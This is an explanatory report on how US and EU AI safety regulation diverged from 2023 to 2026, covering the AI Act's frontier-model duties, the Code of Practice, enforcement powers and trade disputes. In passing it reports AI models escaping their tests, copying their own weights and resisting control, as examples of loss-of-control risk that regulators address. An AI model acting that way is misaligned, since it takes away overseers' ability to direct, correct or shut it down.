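# How the United States and the European Union Diverged on AI Safety Regulation in 2026

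## Two approaches at the start of 2026

Between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and the United States moved in opposite directions on AI safety regulation. The EU adopted a binding law, the AI Act, and in 2026 began to enforce the part that governs developers of the most capable models. The US federal government cancelled its existing reporting rules and dealt with developers through voluntary testing, a company pledge and occasional orders on national-security grounds. Most of these developers are American and sell their products in Europe, so the same few firms have had to deal with both governments over the same models.

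### What governments fear

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. It is trained on a very broad body of data and used for unrelated tasks, such as drafting contracts, writing software and probing computer networks for weak points. Few companies can afford to build one; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the best known. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers have trouble specifying which ones they mean, and they tend to define them by the amount of computation used in training, which can be measured.

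The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set out the harms that Joe Biden's administration feared from AI models. A model might let people without expertise make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, find and exploit software flaws by itself against many targets, or escape human oversight by deceiving the people in charge. The chance of such large-scale harm is called frontier risk. EU law uses its own term, systemic risk, and places extra duties on developers whose models pose it.

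AI safety means keeping AI systems from causing harm, including harm they cause by acting outside human control. AI security, as US officials use the phrase, means protection against attackers and hostile states. Three US agencies separated the two quite sharply in guidance issued in October 2026. They defined a cybersecurity incident as one in which a computer system or its data is the target, and a "control incident" as one in which the AI is the source because it has taken significant actions that nobody instructed. If an outsider hijacks an AI agent with planted commands, the agencies count the agent's resulting actions as instructed, according to *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a legal commentary on the guidance in the National Law Review.

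In practice the categories overlap. The US government treats a model that helps a terrorist grow a pathogen as a security problem, and it remained interested in testing for that danger after the change of president in 2025. A model that escapes its operator's control, with no enemy involved, is harder to classify that way.

### Who can bind whom

A federal law in the United States is an act of Congress. It can impose duties on companies directly, and it stays in force until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can apply to companies only where the Constitution or an existing law already gives the executive that power, and any later president can cancel it. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise, and a company that breaks one usually risks only embarrassment.

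The White House sets American AI policy, partly through its Office of Science and Technology Policy, directed by Michael Kratsios. The Commerce Department controls exports of sensitive technology and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reported that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Donald Trump's preferred term for AI in general.

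CAISI has no law of its own either. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress could also impose safety duties on developers by statute, but at the start of 2026 it had passed no general law on frontier risk. In December 2025 Trump had signed an order aimed at states writing their own AI laws.

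The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member governments, amend and adopt them. The AI Act is a "regulation", a type of EU law that applies in every member state without further national legislation. The AI Office, part of the Commission, enforces it against developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and go into many products. Repealing or amending such a law takes a Commission proposal and the consent of both Parliament and Council, so no official can undo it alone, and EU rules are slow to make or change.

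### Washington, from Biden's order to the AI Action Plan

Biden signed his order on 30 October 2023. Under its strongest provision, the Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring regular reports from any company that was developing a powerful general model or intended to. The provision relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents certain powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to describe their training runs and how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, and how the weights were protected from theft. Finally, they had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers play the attacker and look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government published testing guidance, these results had to cover certain subjects, including help with biological weapons, the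 discovery of software flaws and the possibility that a model might copy itself.

Under an interim threshold, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (elementary calculations), or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full capacity, would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days. The reporting provision did not require companies to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model.

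Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which lists the order fifty-ninth of 78 items. The opening statement of purpose concerns diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and does not mention AI.

Kratsios gave reasons six months later, at an event transcribed by the Washington think tank CSIS as *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). He said that fear had driven almost all of the previous administration's decisions on AI, and that Biden's order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". The order's computation thresholds were arbitrary, as any such cut-off is, but they determined who had to report and did not limit what a company could release. The administration's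 better objection was to where reporting might lead. The U.S. government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) complains that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime".

The best-known statement of the new policy came from Vice-President JD Vance at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He argued that heavy regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also said that the loudest calls for safety rules often come from firms that already lead the market, and that a government should ask whether a rule would serve the public or the firm requesting it.

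That suspicion is sensible in general, because a large company can absorb compliance costs that would ruin a small one. Vance gave the example of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which had led some firms to block European users. But it is a weak argument against Biden's reporting duty, because a training run of 10^26 operations was far beyond the start-ups and graduate students Vance said he wanted to protect. The burden would have fallen on the incumbents. Near the end of his speech he said that safety concerns did not all "go out the window", but he did not emphasise them, and the United States did not sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI. More than 60 countries did, including China, as Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’*.

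In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created CAISI by renaming the US AI Safety Institute, which Biden's administration had set up to test models. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gave the centre the job of reaching voluntary agreements with developers and evaluating "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The examples did not include escape from human control, which had been in Biden's definition, although "such as" leaves the list open. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece for the Harvard Kennedy School, read the renaming as a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness.

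The AI Action Plan, which the White House released three weeks after Carvao's piece, only partly supports that reading. Much of it is deregulatory. It called on agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI, and to consider withholding AI-related funds from states whose own rules would make the money less effective. But it also kept a good deal of evaluation work. CAISI was to test frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, on the reasoning that adversaries' models will probably soon be able to do whatever American models can do now. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was to lead a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces the output it does), control and resistance to manipulation. The stated reason was that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood",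 much as safety researchers had been arguing. The plan also recommended preparing federal incident-response teams for failures of AI systems.

The plan was stricter than Biden's order on one point, DNA screening. Both tied federal research money to the use of suppliers that screen their orders for dangerous sequences. Biden's order accepted a supplier's own attestation that it did so, whereas the plan called for an enforcement mechanism.

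Biden's order required companies above the threshold to give the government their test results, but the plan does not. Under the plan, CAISI tests "in partnership with" developers, which in practice means those that agree. The plan is a list of recommended actions for federal agencies, so a developer that ignored it would break no rule.

### Brussels and the AI Act

The European Union took a more direct route. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Parliament and Council adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force that August. The Act covers AI in general, from hiring software to medical devices. One chapter sets binding duties for providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, with additional duties for providers whose models carry systemic risk.

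EU legislators phased in the AI Act over three years. Bans on a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025, and the duties of general-purpose AI (GPAI) providers from 2 August 2025. The Commission was to gain the power to enforce those duties, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. On the original timetable, most of the remaining provisions, including those for many "high-risk" uses, also applied from that day, and the last from August 2027. So at the start of 2026, developers of frontier models already had legal obligations in the EU, but the Commission could not yet enforce them.

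European leaders' views were closer to Vance's than he suggested. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, told the same Paris summit that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe", but she also promised to simplify the rules and cut red tape, and announced that a European investment drive had reached €200 billion. Emmanuel Macron, the French president and host, presented Europe as a third way between the American and Chinese models. As of early 2025, both sides worried about overregulation, but the EU wanted to ease a law it intended to keep, while the Trump administration did not want a law of that kind at all.

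### Kratsios in New Delhi

A year after Paris, the summit moved to New Delhi. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) dates the American speech to 20 February, the closing day. Kratsios (2026) stated the US position in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*: "We totally reject global governance of AI."

His first reason was sovereignty. He said AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people, and that international schemes are either symbolic or take away some of a nation's self-determination. He also argued that the bottleneck is getting people and businesses to use AI, which "bureaucracies and centralized control" make harder. He said a policy built around "speculative risks" would do the most harm to developing countries, which are already falling behind, and would shield established companies from competition.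 He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, keep up "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, whose potential he thought the world had left unrealised for decades, and warned that controls imposed in the name of safety make tyrannical use of AI more likely.

Kratsios called safeguards necessary if the public is to trust AI, and he favoured rules for particular uses and sectors, built on existing ones. The national framework he wanted from Congress would protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers, families and communities, but he did not include frontier risk among its aims. He spent most of the second half of the speech promoting American chips, models and financing as the quickest way for other countries to gain an AI capability of their own.

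The administration's position on global governance had hardened. In Paris, Vance had called for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI, and the Action Plan proposed that diplomats use American influence in international bodies to press for governance that favours innovation. In September 2025, Kratsios told the United Nations that the US rejected all efforts by such bodies at "centralized control and global governance", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*. On the morning of Kratsios' New Delhi speech, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, described a new 40-member expert panel, intended to do for AI what the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for global warming. He said its aim was to "make human control a technical reality".

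The administration did not accept that the EU was free to regulate AI on its own territory as it liked. The argument from sovereignty, taken at face value, would allow this, since the AI Act is the law of 27 countries that made it through their common institutions. But Vance had said in Paris that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments putting more pressure on its technology companies, and in June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce gave CAISI the task, among others, of guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

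## The EU's binding rules for the most capable models

The European rules that matter most to American developers of frontier models are Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act. They apply to "providers", the companies that develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. Articles 51 and 52 determine which models are classified as having systemic risk, Articles 53 to 55 list the providers' duties, and Article 56 is the basis for codes of practice that explain how to meet those duties. Only the AI Office enforces these rules, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) points out, so a provider answers to one regulator in Brussels rather than 27 national ones.

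### When a model carries systemic risk

The Commission first has to decide whether a model is general-purpose. Its guidelines normally count a model if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. However, a larger model may be too specialised to count, and a smaller one may be versatile enough. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original computation, so most businesses that build on existing models do not take on a provider's duties.

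The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that comes from the "high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models and significantly affects the EU market, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. It can spread widely through the products built on these models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do. The threshold therefore rises as the most advanced models improve, and a model that met it in 2024 might be ordinary by 2026.

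Like Biden's order, the Act uses computation as a stand-in for capability. Under *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. That is a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's order, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would trigger the European duties but would have fallen below the American threshold.

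Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission should usually receive the notice before training ends. The provider may argue in its notice that the model does not carry systemic risk, for instance because it falls well short of the best models. The duties still apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, and they end only if the Commission accepts the argument, on the day it informs the provider.

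The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who support the AI Office. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

Kratsios's complaint about arbitrary limits also applies to the EU's 10^25 threshold, but the EU uses the figure only as a presumption. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate models that fall below the threshold. When better algorithms or hardware make the threshold obsolete, the Commission must adjust it, and can do so without proposing a new law.

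### What providers must do

All GPAI providers have four basic duties under Article 53. They must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested the model and show it to the AI Office on request. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and they must publish a summary of the content used for training. Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before putting a model on the market.

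Providers of open-source models do not have to meet the documentation duties or appoint a representative if they publish the weights and let anyone use and modify the model. They lose this exemption if the model carries systemic risk. That seems right, because a freely downloadable model can be as useful to an attacker as a paid one, and its developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. They must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies. They must also protect the model and the hardware that stores it against theft and misuse.

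Article 55 goes further than Biden's reporting duty because it also obliges companies to act on what their tests find. Providers have to do their safety work before release, but they do not need a licence or have to wait for the AI Office to approve the model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* therefore overstates the European requirement when it describes American labs as facing demands for "pre-release review" from both Washington and Brussels.

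The duties are also very general. The Act sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be and does not define "undue delay" in days. The Code of Practice supplies much of the missing detail.

### The Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk. In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) turn the four duties of Article 55 into ten commitments.

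A company that signs must first write a safety and security framework, a document describing how it decides whether a model is too dangerous. For each main risk, the company defines tiers by what a model can do, such as how much it would help someone attack a power grid. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the current model has reached. The company states which safeguards each tier would require and estimates when its models will reach the next one. It sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it, and reviews it at least once a year after the model goes on sale.

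Companies have to identify risks for themselves, but every signatory must assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of important decision-makers
- loss of control, which the Code describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model"

Lutnick's list of example risks for CAISI left out loss of control. The Code links loss of control with deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in a model's goals, and gives it the same status as weapons risks.

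The company then analyses each risk, tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed. It may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict the model or take it off the market.

The Code's weak point is that each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. With no common limit, two companies with equally dangerous models could reach different decisions and both claim to have followed their frameworks. The main check is that each company must justify its criteria to the AI Office, which can disagree. Signing the Code does not protect a company whose justification is poor, because the Code's opening pages state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

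The company puts this justification in a safety and security model report, which the AI Office must receive by the time the model reaches the market. The report describes the model, its expected uses, the test results and the safeguards. It must explain why the company considers the risk acceptable and what would change that judgment. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can check the company's interpretation of the results. If no independent outside evaluator took part, the company must justify that too. A signatory acting in good faith may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim version without delay. Signatories generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months.

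The Code requires companies to protect their models against a group of roughly ten professional hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Companies must also guard against insiders, including a model that tries to copy its own weights out of storage. They must plan for stronger attackers, such as foreign intelligence services, if they expect to face them. These security requirements do not apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

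The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the first report on a serious incident:

| Incident in which the model was involved | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their removal by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
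| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident. The company must file a report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to file one.

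### Who signed and who refused

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the code, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025, the day before the providers' duties took effect. The Commission's list of signatories, on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, and Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe. The list does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers.

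Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about the detail, since the two-day deadline and the tests by outside evaluators are in the Code but not the Act. But companies can use other methods to comply. Meta has the same legal duties as the signatories and must show the Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means".

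Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covers frontier risks. It said the rest would harm innovation and called the copyright provisions overreach. It must show that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules some other way.

Signing has some practical advantages. According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission promises signatories more trust under its guidelines, while other providers should expect to receive more requests for information and to answer them in more detail. The Commission also promised to be lenient in the first year with signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment, but that promise expired on 2 August 2026.

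### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Postponing other parts of the Act did not change this date, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said when enforcement began that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale" (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, but this extra time will probably matter less as companies replace those models.

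The Commission's mildest power is to request information under Article 91. It can demand the documents that providers have to keep and anything else it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and warn of the fine for false or incomplete answers. The Scientific Panel can ask the Commission to send a request on its behalf.

The AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It may hire independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. When the European Commission published draft procedures for these evaluations in March 2026, the law firm CMS (2026) noted that the access powers could be broad and advised companies to prepare early. The Commission has since adopted the procedures.

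Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a provider to correct its documentation or copyright practices, or to reduce a systemic risk. It can order a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so the AI Office cannot impose new safeguards merely because a company's report is unconvincing. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If a provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission may make the offer legally binding and close the matter.

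Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds are breaking the rules, refusing a request for information or giving a misleading answer, denying access for an evaluation, and failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear its defence. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

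The two caps are equal at a turnover of €500 million (€15 million ÷ 0.03). Above that, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion faces at most €600 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion. Below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 30% of a year's revenue for a provider with a turnover of €50 million. Vance's worry about rules that crush small firms has some basis here, although the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

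A rich developer could probably absorb a fine of a few hundred million euros. An order to withdraw from the market would be harder to accept, because the developer would lose its European customers to a competitor while the order lasted.

### Whether Brussels can govern American developers

The law is fairly clear that the duties depend on where a company offers its model, not where it has its headquarters. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a lab with an American address is still within the EU regulator's reach.

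However, the Act mostly does not apply if a lab in California develops a dangerous model and never makes it available in Europe. The Commission's guidelines do cover a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product it sells to others. Under the guidelines, an unreleased model that writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Paris might therefore be covered. The guidelines are not binding, though, and the Court of Justice would make the final decision on what the Act covers.

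Supporters of the EU's approach often expect the rules to work beyond Europe through the "Brussels effect", a term coined by the legal scholar Anu Bradford. A company that sells in many countries may find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to operate differently in each market. This is plausible for much of the Code. A model has one set of weights and usually one safety team, so tests for dangerous capabilities done to comply with EU rules also benefit customers in Texas. Securing the weights against theft likewise protects people outside the EU.

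There is some evidence of the effect. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the Code's safety and security chapter might indicate which practices would shape expectations worldwide. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, draws primarily on the EU Code and secondarily on California's law and companies' existing policies. But a template does not prove that anyone has changed their behaviour. Several developers had similar safety policies before the Code existed, and they may have signed it because it added little to what they were already doing.

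The effect is weaker where a company can treat Europe separately. Model reports and incident reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most summaries with sensitive material removed. A company can add a safeguard for European users only, release a model in America first, or leave Europe out. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a coming multimodal version of its Llama model (one that handles images as well as text) from the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. If the best models arrive late or not at all, European businesses lose out, and the Commission loses leverage over the developers because its threat to remove a model from the market has little effect on a company that has already decided to stay away.

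The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has proposed 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising GPAI models alone. The present team has to check long technical reports from companies that know their models far better than any outsider can.

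Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight, sensibly concluded that the Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She also wanted it to use its powers early, because the first three to six months "are likely to set the tone for years".

The Commission's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, according to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, which adds that in this respect "nothing changes in August". The Commission sent its first formal requests for information after incidents in July 2026 in which AI models escaped from their tests.

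Dialogue is a reasonable way for a small office to learn about a new technology, and companies may be more open when they are not preparing for litigation. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that enforcement can start slowly without failing. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the first duties taking effect in 2023, and that platforms began to take the law more seriously even though none of the early cases produced a fine in the first year.

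But dialogue depends on the developer's goodwill. According to The Next Web, the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026 to share it. The Commission could only ask at that time, but since August it has been able to fine a provider that refuses access, if the model falls under the Act.

The Code requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security laws require redactions. If the US government classified the results of a test of a model's hacking abilities, an American developer could therefore withhold them from the office without breaking the Code.

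## Europe's delay of part of the AI Act and American trade pressure

On 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start fining GPAI providers, an amendment to the AI Act came into force that postponed many of the law's other duties by a year or more. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, "omnibus" being the EU term for a law that amends several others at once. Most of the evidence points to European causes for the delay rather than American pressure, although American officials had by then been attacking Europe's technology rules for about a year and a half.

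### What the omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June.

The main delay applies to "high-risk" AI systems. A system is a finished product, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and may contain a general-purpose model. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone tools for sensitive decisions in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. Others are safety components of products covered by their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. Companies that sell either kind must manage the risks, check data quality,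 keep technical records and make sure that a human can oversee the system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) set these dates:

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems on sale before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
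| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual imagery | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Enforcement of the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |

A system already on the market when its compliance date arrives does not have to comply until its maker significantly changes the design. Under the omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold one unit before that date may keep selling identical units afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

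Lawmakers also loosened some smaller duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take steps to help staff learn. Lawmakers moved machinery from the AI Act's main rules to its own safety law, which the Commission must update with matching AI requirements by August 2028. Firms with up to 750 employees and €150 million in revenue get simpler paperwork, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

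The new ban covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company violates the ban if it sells a system designed to make such material, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from its general image generator and it has not installed reasonable safeguards. The ban therefore covers much more than the "nudification" apps that prompted it. A user violates it only by using a system to make the prohibited material.

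The omnibus left the GPAI rules almost unchanged. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, describe one change to that chapter. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through a formal implementing act, because lawmakers reasoned that these codes have limited legal effect.

In one respect the omnibus gave the AI Office more power over American developers. The Office now has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own GPAI model, with a few exceptions such as critical infrastructure. It will therefore usually supervise both a developer's model and the chatbot built on it. It also supervises AI systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. For both kinds of system, its officials can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until the company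 complies.

### The European arguments over delay

The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act describes the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves European standards bodies to write the detailed specifications. A company that follows a standard can presume that it complies with the law, but without one it has to judge for itself what the law requires. Many national authorities that were supposed to supervise the rules were late as well. According to the recitals, keeping the August 2026 date would have raised companies' costs too much. When presenting the proposal, Virkkunen denied that the Commission was "backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*.

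That explanation has some merit. The Decoder reported that Joerg Heidrich, a German IT lawyer, doubted that the result was as friendly to innovation as the Commission said, but thought that companies could not in practice have met the original deadline.

In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for the AI Act to be paused. The next month the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French model developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause that would have covered the GPAI duties, which the eventual delay left out. The Commission rejected a pause at the time.

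Competitiveness was the other motive. EU leaders had asked for simpler laws, and since February 2025 the Commission has proposed ten omnibus packages on subjects including farming, chemicals, defence and cars, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. The Commission's announcement, *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), places the AI omnibus in the same programme.

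Parliament and Council were stricter than the Commission in some places. The Commission wanted the start of the high-risk duties to depend on whether the supporting tools were ready, but Parliament and Council set fixed dates, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) describes. The Commission also proposed ending the requirement that companies register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The final law keeps that requirement and only shortens the form.

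Critics mainly objected that the delay would let some systems escape the law for good. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that a hiring system that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 may stay outside the law indefinitely unless its maker substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, called this a loophole and warned that it gives companies a reason to launch their riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations.

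The exemption existed before the omnibus, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it for stand-alone systems. The exemption probably matters most for simple scoring tools that a company can leave unchanged for years. A product built on a frontier model changes often, and each change could end its exemption.

Opponents also objected to how the Commission had prepared the changes. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that track lobbying, reported that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business and 16% were with NGOs. The EU's data protection authorities supported the simplification in January 2026 but asked for stronger protection of fundamental rights.

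Others thought that the omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act asks too much of high-risk systems and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real", since Brussels had only given itself more time. She has a point about the substance, because most of the high-risk duties survive and companies will face roughly the same law in December 2027, ideally with the standards in place.

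### American pressure, in order

Most American complaints are about two platform laws from 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and very large platforms to deal with wider harms as well. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restrains the biggest platforms from using their position against competitors, for instance by favouring their own services in search results. Neither law is about frontier models, although ChatGPT now faces the DSA's strict rules (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026).

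The Trump administration also objected to the AI Act. Besides Vance's speech in Paris, the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in spring 2025 to oppose the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission published the Code anyway that July.

On 21 August 2025 the two sides issued a joint statement on trade. The United States agreed to cap its tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and both promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make content companies pay telecoms operators for traffic. The statement did not name the AI Act, the DSA or the DMA, and the Commission maintained that its digital laws had not been up for negotiation.

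Within days of the truce, Trump threatened tariffs over digital taxes and platform rules. In early September the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion for breaching antitrust rules, and Trump responded by threatening a Section 301 investigation (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative investigate foreign practices that unfairly burden American commerce and respond with tariffs or other penalties.

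In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies. It named SAP, DHL and Mistral among firms that had long had free access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The dispute over taxes and platforms made Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, a possible target.

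On 23 December the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for technology until 2024. The others worked for groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, accused them of pressing American platforms to censor American views. Breton had also overseen the AI Act's passage, but the department's complaint against him was about the Digital Services Act.

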